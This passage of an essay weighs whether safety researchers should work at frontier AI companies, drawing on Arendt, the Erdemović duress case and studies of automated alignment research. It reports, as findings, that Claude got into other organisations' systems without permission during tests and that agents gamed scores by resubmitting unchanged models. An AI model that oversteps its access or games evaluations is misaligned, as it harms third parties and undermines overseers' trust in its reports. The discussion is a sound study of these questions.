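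The Jewish councils are a harder case, because their members had some room to choose a policy. In occupied Europe the Germans ordered Jewish communities to set up councils, which ran the ghettos' housing, food supply and hospitals. The councils also had to carry out German orders, which in many places came to include helping with deportations. Many members hoped to save some people by cooperating.

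Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political philosopher who had fled the Nazis, condemned the councils in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her book on the trial of the SS officer who organised the deportations. She argued that without organisation or leaders, the Jews would have suffered chaos and misery, but fewer would have died. The book caused a furore, and critics objected that she was blaming victims who had been forced to collaborate (Open Culture, *Hannah Arendt on "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship"*, 2026).

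In *Judenrat* (1972), the historian Isaiah Trunk examined the records of Jewish councils across Eastern Europe and found that some obeyed almost every order, while others helped people escape or supported armed resistance. Adam Czerniaków, who led the Warsaw council, killed himself in July 1942 rather than help with the deportations. Trunk concluded that the councils' participation in deportations made no substantial difference to the final outcome in Eastern Europe. In the Soviet territories, the Germans shot enormous numbers of Jews with little help from any council.

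Trunk's conclusion undermines Arendt's claim that the councils increased the number of deaths, but it also undermines the hope that led many council members to cooperate. In September 1942 Chaim Rumkowski, who led the council in Łódź, asked parents to give up their children so that the ghetto's workers might live. The ghetto lasted until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in Poland, and then the Germans deported nearly everyone who was left. Rumkowski's policy failed, but he can still be defended on the ground that he acted under a terrible threat. A safety researcher whose plan to reduce the danger fails does not have that defence.

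### Arendt on choosing the lesser evil

Arendt was at least as hard on Germans who had not been victims. After the war, officials who had served the Nazis said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. They claimed that they had helped at least a few people, while those who resigned had thought only of their precious souls. Arendt attacked this defence in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, which the Montréal Review republished in 2023.

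She grants that the argument might have made political sense if the officials had tried to overthrow Hitler early on, since a totalitarian regime can be overthrown only from within unless it loses a war. But most of the people who used it were civil servants, not conspirators, and the regime couldn't have survived without their expert knowledge.

Her best-known objection is that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also thinks that totalitarian governments use the argument deliberately, to get officials and the public used to evil. The murder of the Jews came after a long series of smaller measures, and people cooperated with each one because refusing would supposedly make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. Each choice may have looked reasonable compared with the alternative at the time, but nobody compared it with where they had started.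 A safety team could make the same mistake by agreeing to test a model for three weeks when the managers wanted two, then for two when they wanted one.

She also answers defendants who said that somebody else would have done the same. She agrees that this is true of a bureaucracy, which treats everyone in it as a replaceable cog, but says that a court tries a person and will ask why he became a cog or remained one. She quotes with approval a Talmudic rule that a community told to hand over one man for everyone's safety must not surrender him. Rumkowski was wrong by that rule, whatever his chances of success.

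In *Complicity and Lesser Evils* (2021), the legal philosopher David Luban tests Arendt's view on two lawyers who kept their posts in the Third Reich. He accepts that both saved lives. Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the Nazis from the start and died as a member of the resistance. Bernhard Lösener was a Nazi by conviction and the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. In 1935 he helped draft the Nuremberg race laws, and he later claimed to have secretly fought the persecution. Luban points out that softening an evil policy usually means carrying it out, and Lösener could argue for milder race laws only by helping to write them.

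Luban concludes that Arendt's position is "too stark and too simple", which seems right. Arendt claims that only people who withdrew from public life altogether avoided being implicated in the regime's crimes. Even if this is true, some of the people implicated may have been right to stay, as Lepora and Goodin said of the doctors in the Rwandan refugee camps. Arendt also limits most of her claims to totalitarian societies, where any job of public significance required accepting the regime's principles. An AI researcher can leave the industry and still have a public life. That makes it much easier to ask her to leave, but it also means that if she stays, she can criticise her employer in ways that Lösener could not.

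### Duress and the Erdemović case

Duress is a threat so serious that it may excuse a person for doing something wrong. Philosophers and lawyers distinguish an excuse from a justification. An act is justified if it was permissible in the circumstances, as when a firefighter breaks down a door to reach a fire. A person is excused if the act was wrong but they aren't fully to blame for it, as when a driver has an unforeseeable seizure and hits a cyclist.

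Arendt thought people had forgotten this difference. She quotes the novelist Mary McCarthy, who said that a man who points a gun at you and orders you to kill your friend "is tempting you, that is all". Arendt says a threat to your life might be a legal excuse but is never a moral justification.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, had to decide whether coercion is even a full legal excuse in *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997). According to the appeal judgement, Erdemović's unit received orders to go to a farm on 16 July 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces had captured the town of Srebrenica. Busloads of Muslim men and boys began to arrive, and over about five hours the soldiers shot around 1,200 of them. Erdemović, who was 23, refused at first. His commander told him that he could hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims.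 He obeyed, and believed he had killed about seventy people himself.

He told the court that if he had refused, he would have died, his family would have been hurt, and "nothing would have been changed". The first judges to hear his case thought he hadn't proved the threat and sentenced him to ten years.

He appealed, and in October 1997 three of the five judges held that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. The ICTY's summary, *Erdemović Case* (1997), sets out the reasoning of two of the three, Judges McDonald and Vohrah. They found no settled international rule, because civil-law systems, as in most of continental Europe, generally allow the defence even for murder, while common-law systems like England's do not. So they considered what the rule should achieve, and reasoned that if duress excused killing, criminals could give their agents immunity by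 threatening them. Soldiers also accept some risk of death as part of their job. A judge who felt sorry for the defendant could still reduce his sentence, even to nothing.

Antonio Cassese, who presided, disagreed. In his *Separate and Dissenting Opinion* (1997) he argued that duress can excuse any crime if it meets four conditions:

- the person faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb
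- there was no adequate way to avert it
- the crime was not disproportionate to the threat
- the person had not voluntarily brought the situation about

Cassese thought that someone who killed another person to save himself might never meet the third condition, since no judge can weigh one life against another. But if the victims were going to die whatever he did, refusing would only have added his own death to theirs. Cassese imagines a van driver who learns on arrival that he has been taking prisoners to their execution. The killers order him to shoot a prisoner or be shot himself, to give him a reason to keep quiet. Cassese didn't think the law could require him to become a martyr. A token sentence wouldn't solve the problem, because convicting the driver would still imply that he should have chosen to die. Judge Stephen, the other dissenter, added that the old English rule requiring a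 man to die rather than kill an innocent person was about choosing between two lives, and had never covered cases where the victim would die anyway.

Cassese's argument is one of the most persuasive versions of the claim that someone else would have done it, but it wouldn't help an ordinary employee. For Cassese, the certainty of the victims' deaths matters because the soldier would have lost his life by refusing and saved nobody. An employee who would lose only a salary by refusing doesn't meet the first condition, so the question of proportion never comes up. Williams's chemist George, whose family is in difficulty, wouldn't meet it either. Cassese also warned that a court might find it too speculative to say that the victims would have died anyway.

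Erdemović's own story shows how uncertain such claims can be. After the killings at the farm, a lieutenant colonel ordered him to help shoot another 500 men in a public building in the nearby village of Pilica. He refused again, and this time he didn't have to take part, because three comrades backed him. Others apparently killed the 500 men, but his refusal showed that disobeying an order was not always fatal.

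The case went back to new judges, and Erdemović pleaded guilty to a war crime. In March 1998 they sentenced him to five years in prison. According to their judgement, *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1998), both sides agreed that he had acted under duress, and the judges found a real risk that he would have died if he had disobeyed. They also gave him credit for his youth, remorse, help to the prosecutors and confession before anyone suspected him, so we can't infer from the sentence how much the duress alone reduced it.

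He said he had joined the Bosnian Serb army to feed his family. He chose his unit because it had other non-Serbs in it, had no reputation for brutality at the time and would, he thought, be destroying artillery and not killing people. These facts matter for Cassese's fourth condition, under which a person can't plead duress if he freely and knowingly joined a group set on committing such crimes. A researcher who joins an AI company despite its chief executive's public warnings has also made her choice knowingly.

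### How close is the comparison?

The researcher in this table does safety work, not capability work.

| | Volunteer guard | Coerced overseer | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse | Free | Refusal may bring torture or death | Free, usually with other good options |
| Pay | A wage | Survival, perhaps extra food | Often a very high salary |
| Certainty of harm | Certain | Certain | Disputed |
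| Intention to harm | Hurts prisoners on purpose | Hurts people under threat, or pretends to | Means to prevent harm |
| Power to moderate | 10%, by assumption | Small, but sometimes visible at once | Uncertain and slow to show |
| Who bears the risk | The prisoners | The overseer and fellow victims | Everyone, including the researcher |

The researcher's freedom and her pay make her much more like the volunteer. Some employees do face real pressure, such as an engineer who could lose her right to live in the country if she resigned. That might reduce her blame for staying, but it is not the kind of threat Cassese had in mind. Pay matters mainly as evidence about motives. Extra soup could keep a prisoner alive, so we can't infer much about his character from his wanting it. But a salary of several hundred thousand dollars gives a researcher a reason to overrate the good she is doing.

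The safety researcher's work makes her much less like the guard. A guard who is 90% as brutal still beats prisoners and only does slightly less of what is wrong, whereas a researcher who looks for dangerous faults in a model isn't doing a milder version of anything wrong. If she contributes to a catastrophe, it would be through other people's later decisions, and the catastrophe might never happen. The guard more closely resembles a capability engineer who says she will push the models forward a little less recklessly than the next candidate.

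Like Northup, the researcher shares the danger with the people she hopes to protect. But the other people in Epps's fields agreed to Northup's plan and took part in it, while the public has made no such agreement with safety researchers. Most people don't know what a safety team does or what it has given up to keep its influence.

The historical cases show that coercion can excuse a person whose choice was wrong, and that a free person needs a different defence. They also give us good reason to think that being kinder than one's replacement isn't enough when the work itself is cruelty. But they can't show that working on AI is wrong. Everyone who answers the poll already knows what a concentration camp is for, whereas people disagree about whether AI companies are doing something terrible, and someone who compares the two has assumed that the companies are.

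### Is competition a kind of duress?

AI companies often say that they can't slow down because their rivals wouldn't. The LessWrong participant who compared a company that stops alone to a country that disarms alone came close to saying that competition forces the company to keep going. If so, perhaps the company's staff are under compulsion too.

Even if the argument works for the company, which may lose its customers and investors if it slows down, it doesn't apply to an employee. She loses a job if she resigns, but no rival is threatening her.

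A safety researcher might do better to plead necessity, which Cassese describes as broader than duress because it includes dangers that don't come from another person's threats, such as starvation. She could say that a careless company may build something that kills everyone, herself included, and that she joined a more careful one to prevent it. That danger is grave enough, but it isn't as immediate as a gun, and she could try to reduce it at a university or in government. Her employer also helps keep the AI race going, and she knew that when she joined. The race may still help justify her choice if her work makes a catastrophe less likely, but if her work doesn't, the race doesn't excuse her either. Arendt would treat competition as she treated the Nazi system, as a circumstance that might reduce a person's blame but couldn't take the blame in that person's place.

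### Tobacco workers and public shame

Many people think it is shameful to work for a tobacco company, and some campaigners want them to feel the same about working in AI. One campaigner argued in an online dispute that critics should publicly condemn everyone who leads, funds, defends or works in the industry. He included safety staff, whose work he called performative safety-washing (using safety work to make a company look more careful than it is). He reasoned that nobody will believe critics who say these companies may kill everyone's children but won't say that their employees are doing wrong. He also thought that a decade of polite persuasion had failed, and that well-meaning people who joined the companies to steer them from inside had failed too. He said employees could redeem themselves later by blowing the whistle.

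An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities replied that most people at AI companies are either unremarkable, with a vague story about doing good, or principled and trying hard to improve the world. The employee thought working at an AI company takes less of a moral failure than working for a tobacco company, even though the effects could be much worse. The campaigner found this absurd. He said tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligent AI could kill 8 billion. He thought AI workers feel better about themselves than tobacco workers do only because society has had decades to stigmatise tobacco.

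His figures compare deaths that happen every year with deaths that may never happen, but the comparison holds even if the risk is small. A one in a thousand chance of killing 8 billion people amounts, on average, to 8 million deaths, as many as tobacco causes in a year.

The employee's main defence, also made in the online reply to Alexander, was that most AI workers don't believe their work is so dangerous. Another participant objected that if you work hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud, you still owe something to the customers it robbed. The employee then conceded that negligence or wilful ignorance might be the main moral failing of many people at these companies, but thought most people in their place would share it.

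That defence doesn't cover a safety researcher who joined because she was afraid, even if it covers other staff. Nor does it cover the Anthropic employee who saw around a 25% chance that working there is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake. Someone who believes that has to justify the job by the 75% chance that it isn't such a mistake, and by the good the work would then do. A tobacco company does employ people in a similar position, such as a chemist who tries to make cigarettes safer. Whether we should admire the chemist depends on whether the new cigarettes are really safer or only persuade smokers not to quit.

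Other critics of the industry opposed the shaming campaign for different reasons. One was willing to call the work evil, but not most of the people who do it, because he thought that calling someone evil makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, much of whose extended family had died in the Holocaust, called participants' comparisons to Eichmann abhorrent and said they gave him no wish to talk to the people making them. A Jewish participant answered that it would be irresponsible to learn nothing from that history about one's own conduct. Both could be right, since Arendt's warning about lesser evils is useful to someone who applies it to her own career but much less likely to persuade anyone who hears it as an accusation of mass murder.

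The Anthropic employee suggested criticising specific acts instead, such as a company breaking its commitments, a person taking a role that contradicts their stated principles, or a person hiding their real beliefs to stay in favour. People who disagree about whether anyone should work at an AI company could still agree that these acts are wrong. A safety researcher who has told the public that her employer is careful, while believing that it isn't, would deserve that criticism whether or not she was right to take the job.

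## Does safety work inside a developer reduce the danger or add to it?

A safety researcher who is free to leave can't claim she was coerced, so her best defence is that her work makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether it does depends on the kind of work and on what her employer does with the results.

### What is easier from inside

Besides stronger models and computing power, safety staff at a frontier developer have access to the company's records and to early model versions that it never sells. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude, its AI model, might have had internet access. It found three cases where Claude had got into other organisations' real systems without permission. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, staff came across transcripts that the search had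 missed, and these contained a fourth case.

Only the company could have run that search. But its own tests had caused the incidents, and the fourth might have stayed hidden if no outsider had been due to look.

An insider's fixes can also reach the public sooner. A university researcher who finds a better way to stop models lying has to publish it and hope a developer adopts it. An employee can try it on the next model, and if it works, millions of people may benefit.

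Some safety research depends less on the advantages of working inside a developer. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) suggest that universities might be particularly good places for interpretability research, because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models.

### Could outsiders have done it?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report one of the more impressive recent safety results from inside a company. They tested whether AI agents could do alignment research themselves. They chose ten common faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, they had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix it in a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and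 modify.

Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the small model, and described the method in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes to train the model on one specialised chip. It got a score, shared it with the other four agents and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

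The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would score 50%, because it closed half the gap to a perfect result. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. An agent that scored 80% on two tests and zero on a third would therefore get zero overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This stopped agents from scoring well by fixing only the easy part of a fault.

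For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while six human researchers closed 20%.

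Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. The best human idea for deception also did far better than 20%, since Claude's best method beat it by only a fifth. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

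Outsiders could have done most of this. The small models and the tests were public, and anyone can pay to use Claude. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus chip rental. Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Chen had come through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic has since released the code.

One further experiment did need an insider, because no university has a half-finished frontier model to experiment on. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the 65% comes from the same audit that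 Sonnet 5 was working to score well on, so it probably overstates the improvement.

An earlier Anthropic experiment studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. People may one day have to supervise models stronger than themselves in the same way. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. Anthropic took this as a sign that automating such research is already practical.

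Both experiments had a reliable way to measure success. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research doesn't. On vaguer questions, people and AI agents might all miss the same errors, and a developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe. Automated research could therefore reduce the faults that can be measured while leaving developers overconfident about the rest.

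### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith gave his reasons for moving to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post from November 2025. He went to help write the document that describes Claude's intended character and behavior. One objection is that most of the extinction risk comes from AI systems that would disobey any such document. Carlsmith largely accepts this, but thinks a model could also do terrible damage by following badly chosen instructions. The document might also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

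He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, even counting its part in speeding up the AI race, because frontier developers can do some valuable things that others can't, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can research alignment on the latest models and share the results, show the public examples of frightening AI behaviour, set good standards for the industry and argue for sensible regulation. The industry seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he warns that one should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

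He points out a weakness in this argument in a footnote. He distrusts any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing these things when they would badly hurt its business, and some of the most valuable actions on his list, such as supporting a pause, could be very expensive.

However, Carlsmith's own decision doesn't depend on the company being good overall. Another footnote explains that, as a first guess, an employee should expect to add to whatever effect her institution has on the world, including harm. But her particular work may have the opposite effect, and Carlsmith thinks this is true of several safety researchers he knows, including some at companies he considers worse than Anthropic.

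He mentions two worries that would remain even if her work had good results. The first is that a moral constraint might forbid the work. The second comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Some decision theorists think a person should choose as if she were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. A worried researcher would then have to ask what happens when all the worried researchers join, as in the earlier example of the sixty who keep a company running at full size.

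Carlsmith doesn't try to resolve either worry. He has a fairly strong intuition that the people he knows are right to do this work, though knowing them makes his intuition less persuasive. He concludes that even if the company does net harm, that alone doesn't settle whether they should work there.

Carlsmith applies the decision theory to companies. The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody raced. One might say that Anthropic should therefore stop racing, since it wants everyone to stop. Carlsmith replies that some competitors plan to keep racing regardless, so their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's in the way this argument requires. That seems right about companies, but it is a weaker defense of individual researchers, whose choices are much more closely linked because they read the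 same arguments and often know one another.

Other objections concern where else Carlsmith might be useful. Some people think restraining AI development is the priority and is best done from outside the companies. Carlsmith strongly supports restraint, but answers that most versions of it create time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also agrees that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI, which could encourage groupthink and leave the field badly exposed if the company turns out to be a mistake. He says he is mostly just accepting that downside.

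In the post, he puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic, his new employer, could play an important part in that. He believes that no developer has a plan a prudent civilisation would accept, and that the only decent reason to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) now is that someone else would build it anyway. One reader said that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

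His position is consistent, since a person can think a company should not be allowed to build something and still want it built more safely. But this position assumes that safety work doesn't also help the company build it faster.

### How a safety method becomes a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how safety work can do this:

1. A company trains a model to predict text. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, or with something offensive.
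2. Safety researchers want models to do what people intend, so they develop a way to train them on people's preferences.
3. The trained model responds to what the user is actually asking for and embarrasses the company less often. It is now a product that ordinary people will pay for.
4. The revenue and publicity attract investors, and the company and its rivals buy more chips.
5. The next model is more powerful, and its makers need better safety methods to control it.

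Nobody has to be cynical for this to happen. The researchers at step 2 may care only about safety.

How much harm it did is harder to say. Companies badly wanted usable chatbots and would probably have found another way to make them, so the researchers may only have brought the boom forward, whether by months or by years. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too careful to avoid safety work that speeds up AI, though he sees arguments on both sides.

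The critic who tells every software engineer not to join these companies makes a much broader complaint, that the vast majority of their safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems of alignment. In his view, the company can use what safety researchers produce, so managers don't need to force them into capability work. Better interpretability, for instance, may reveal ways to make models more efficient. Chen and colleagues' method might also be useful to capability engineers, since agents that propose, train and score could presumably work on a test of coding ability as well as one of honesty.

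He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark research but thinks it is too little and too late, given how much more effort goes into making AI powerful.

Much of this risk also applies to research done outside AI companies. METR isn't an AI company, but Delaney and colleagues point out that its tests of whether AI can operate on its own might help anyone trying to build more independent agents. Any developer can also read the methods that universities publish. So the possibility of misuse is mainly a reason to avoid certain kinds of research wherever one works. Working inside a company increases the risk when the result stays secret and gives that company an advantage, or when the researcher adapts it to the company's products.

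### What the companies publish

If safety work mostly serves the product, we would expect companies to do more of the kinds that help sell models. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They considered how each kind of research might make a company's models more useful.

| Kind of research | Share of papers | Possible effect on usefulness |
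|---|---|---|
| Better training on human feedback | 39% | Makes models much more helpful |
| Interpretability | 24% | Could make better models easier to design |
| Robustness (behaving well in unusual situations) | 13% | Lets customers use models where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 11% | May show how to make models more capable |
| Limiting the tendency to seek power | 4% | Could make models less useful |

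The first four kinds account for 69 of the 80 papers. The companies had published only one paper in which researchers deliberately created misbehaving models to study them, and none on controlling models that might be working against their makers. The founding paper on control appeared during that period, but it came from Redwood Research, a small nonprofit.

This fits the critic's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Training on human feedback might attract the most research because it is promising. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's own values and history more than commercial pressure. Delaney and colleagues also couldn't count unpublished work, and companies have good reasons not to publish some work, such as methods for resisting attacks.

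*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) finds that safety's share of published research has been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams have started publishing more. The analysis also warns that publications are a dubious guide to what one really wants to know.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts safety papers across the wider field. Google DeepMind appears on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. But if each paper counts only for the organisation mainly responsible for it, MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, leads with 48 papers, while the Montreal institute Mila has 46 and Google DeepMind has 42. Company researchers often mentor or write with outsiders, who therefore get some of the benefit of having those researchers at a company.

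Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world gaps in AI governance research*, found 1,178 papers on risk and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. The 2025 version of the study found that other researchers cited safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than those from leading universities. That suggests influence, though a famous employer also attracts citations. It also found some signs that the public was seeing less AI research of every kind in 2024 than in 2023, especially from Google DeepMind.

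### Ellen's four reasons

Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against AI development, thinks safety researchers at these companies do harm on balance. His post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024) gives four reasons:

- Safety researchers can't keep up. Other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, so no general method will contain everything the models might do.
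- Safety work helps capability work. It makes models easier to sell, and colleagues who hear about a dangerous ability may be inspired to build it.
- Competition changes the job. Managers can tell a researcher to do work she never signed up for, and long hours among well-paid colleagues may cloud her judgement.
- The company uses her for safety-washing.

Ellen's first reason is the most ambitious. If no method could ever keep up, safety research would be futile at a university too, and stopping AI development would be the only sensible course. Her second reason repeats the problem of human feedback training. How far competition changes people and their jobs depends partly on who holds power inside the companies, and there is separate evidence on that.

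80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a job at one of these companies, occasionally even one outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. It mostly referred Ellen to its guide and didn't answer his reasons one by one.

Ellen had read the first version of the guide. He objected that 80,000 Hours stated with some confidence that a careful leading company could be a huge force for good, but presented the view that slower progress would be better as only a guess. He also doubted that people read any of the warnings before clicking on a job advertisement. 80,000 Hours had removed one of the jobs he complained about. Another reader asked whether an organisation known for helping people do good was lending its reputation to AI companies by advertising their jobs. Ellen's criticisms of the job board seem fairer than his general conclusion, which would need some estimate of how much good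 safety research does.

### Safety-washing

A company that looks careful finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, reassure customers and persuade politicians not to interfere. These benefits make safety-washing appealing, even when the safety work is real. A small team could do excellent research while the company points to that team to deflect questions about everything else it does.

Some people suspect the companies of this because of how they talk. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public writing, found some form of the word "ethics" in 17.2% of its research publications but only 3.8% of its web articles, where OpenAI mostly writes about safety instead. The difference may show which word OpenAI thinks the public prefers, but it is little evidence of how careful the company is.

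Spending would be better evidence. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that the companies' investment in safety jobs looks like a "rounding error" beside their spending on making AI more powerful. She admits her estimate is rough. A few people could still matter a great deal if the company had to wait for their approval.

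Delaney and colleagues point out that a company testing its models for dangerous abilities has reasons to design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to write the tests only partly solves this problem, because the firm may want to be hired again. An evaluator could therefore do her job conscientiously and still help to mislead the public if her managers have chosen what she tests.

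A researcher can limit how much credibility she lends her employer by saying publicly that she doesn't approve of everything it does. Carlsmith wrote his post partly so that nobody would mistake his taking a job at Anthropic for such approval. But most people who hear that a company employs philosophers who are worried about AI will never read their caveats.

### Chalk for a doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work might increase the danger even when it works as intended. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, even though giving it to her seems kind.

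Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety work means that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

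Cappelen and colleagues present an apparently sound argument that we shouldn't do safety work. They offer it as a puzzle, since hardly anyone can accept the conclusion, and invite readers to find the faulty premise.

Slight doubt about the first premise isn't enough to defeat the argument. Suppose that without safety work an early disaster will kill 20,000 people, and that with it there is a 90% chance of no disaster and a 10% chance of a later one that kills 20 million. The expected death toll with safety work is then 2 million, a hundred times higher than without it. An optimist has to believe that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues think this unlikely, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires great precision while destruction requires none. Even if safety kept pace with the danger, a brief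 lapse would do more damage as AI became more powerful.

The comparison with climbing seems weakest when it comes to what happens after a fall. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet goes home, but an AI company that suffers a small disaster keeps its models, chips and staff, and can soon resume where it left off. Cappelen and colleagues answer a related objection by saying that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, but that reply works only if every disaster sends the company back to the start. If it doesn't, refusing to do safety work leads to the early disasters and may not prevent the later, larger one.

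A small disaster could frighten people into stopping. Something like this happened when the attack on Hugging Face prompted Amodei to call for a slower pace, but it didn't require anyone to hold back safety work.

The argument also has a limit, which Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote. If damage has a maximum, it stops applying once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her. Someone who thinks the next few models could already cause human extinction has no reason to withhold the chalk. (They are unsure that there is a maximum, since an AI might do worse things to people than kill them.)

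The argument does not count equally against all safety work either. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary efforts to limit the damage from a failure, unless these encourage faster development. They also accept that fixing handles to the rock might be a great idea, because handles make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. Methods for shutting down or containing a misbehaving model may work like handles. Making a model reliable enough to sell is more like using chalk, which makes a fall less likely but does not help a climber who is already falling.

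### A 25% chance of a horrible mistake

The Anthropic employee who saw a 25% chance that his job is a horrible mistake works on capabilities because he thinks this lowers the risk of extinction overall. He thinks the same work at another AI company would probably be quite bad for the world.

Let B be the good he does if he is right and H the harm he does if he is wrong. His expected effect is 0.75B − 0.25H, which is positive if H is less than three times B. A one in four chance of disaster therefore doesn't by itself make the job wrong. But he calls the possible harm immense, so he needs a reason to think the possible good is more than a third as large.

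The test is harder to pass if benefits have to exceed harms by the margins that 80,000 Hours suggested. At a ratio of 5, the top of its range for side effects, B would have to be at least 1.7 times H. At a ratio of 100, B would have to be 33 times H, which is very hard to believe of work on making AI more powerful.

Uncertainty about whether a safety job reduces the danger also makes it more valuable to find out. Suppose a researcher has a 75% chance of being right that taking the job would help, and that it would do 1 unit of good if he is right and 2 units of harm if he is wrong. Taking the job then has an expected benefit of 0.25. If he could first learn whether he was right, he would take the job only if it helped, and the expected benefit would be 0.75. Learning the answer would therefore add 0.5, twice the expected benefit of taking the job without knowing. No one can learn it for certain,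 but he has a strong reason to keep looking for evidence against his view, including from critics whose salaries don't depend on the answer.

A safety researcher's colleagues may not protect him from error, even if their judgement is good. If a thousand surgeons each had an independent 25% chance of making a mistake, about 750 of them would avoid one. But if a thousand Anthropic employees all rely on the theory that having a careful company at the frontier of AI makes everyone safer, they are mostly right or wrong together.

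A safety researcher relies on that theory much less. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin says nobody should work on capabilities at Anthropic, because he thinks its part in the race makes everyone's death more likely and sooner. But he has no strong view against doing alignment research there, and he calls some of the company's safety work very useful. He mostly means research showing that alignment is hard, since he doubts that the rest will help anyone align a superintelligence soon.

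If he is right, the most valuable thing a safety researcher could produce at a frontier developer may be evidence of a problem, such as a published demonstration that a model deceives its makers. Such a demonstration does very little to help sell the model and doesn't help the developer build a more capable one. Its value depends on whether anyone with the power to slow development takes notice.

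## Do safety staff change the company, or does the company change them?

A safety researcher's own managers are the people best placed to act on her warnings. Many researchers join frontier developers hoping to influence them. Critics expect the companies to influence the researchers instead, so that after a few years they think like everyone else there.

Staff can get something they asked for without having caused it. Their managers may have wanted it anyway, or an accident or a new law may have left the managers little choice. The most convincing evidence of influence would be a case where managers refused, staff applied pressure, and the managers gave way although nothing else had changed. Few cases at AI companies come close to this, and in the closest one the staff weren't asking for more caution.

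### Google and its ethics researchers

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics research team, wrote a paper with outside colleagues about the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They discussed the environmental harm from training, the prejudices that models absorb from their training text, and people's tendency to think software is intelligent because it writes fluently.

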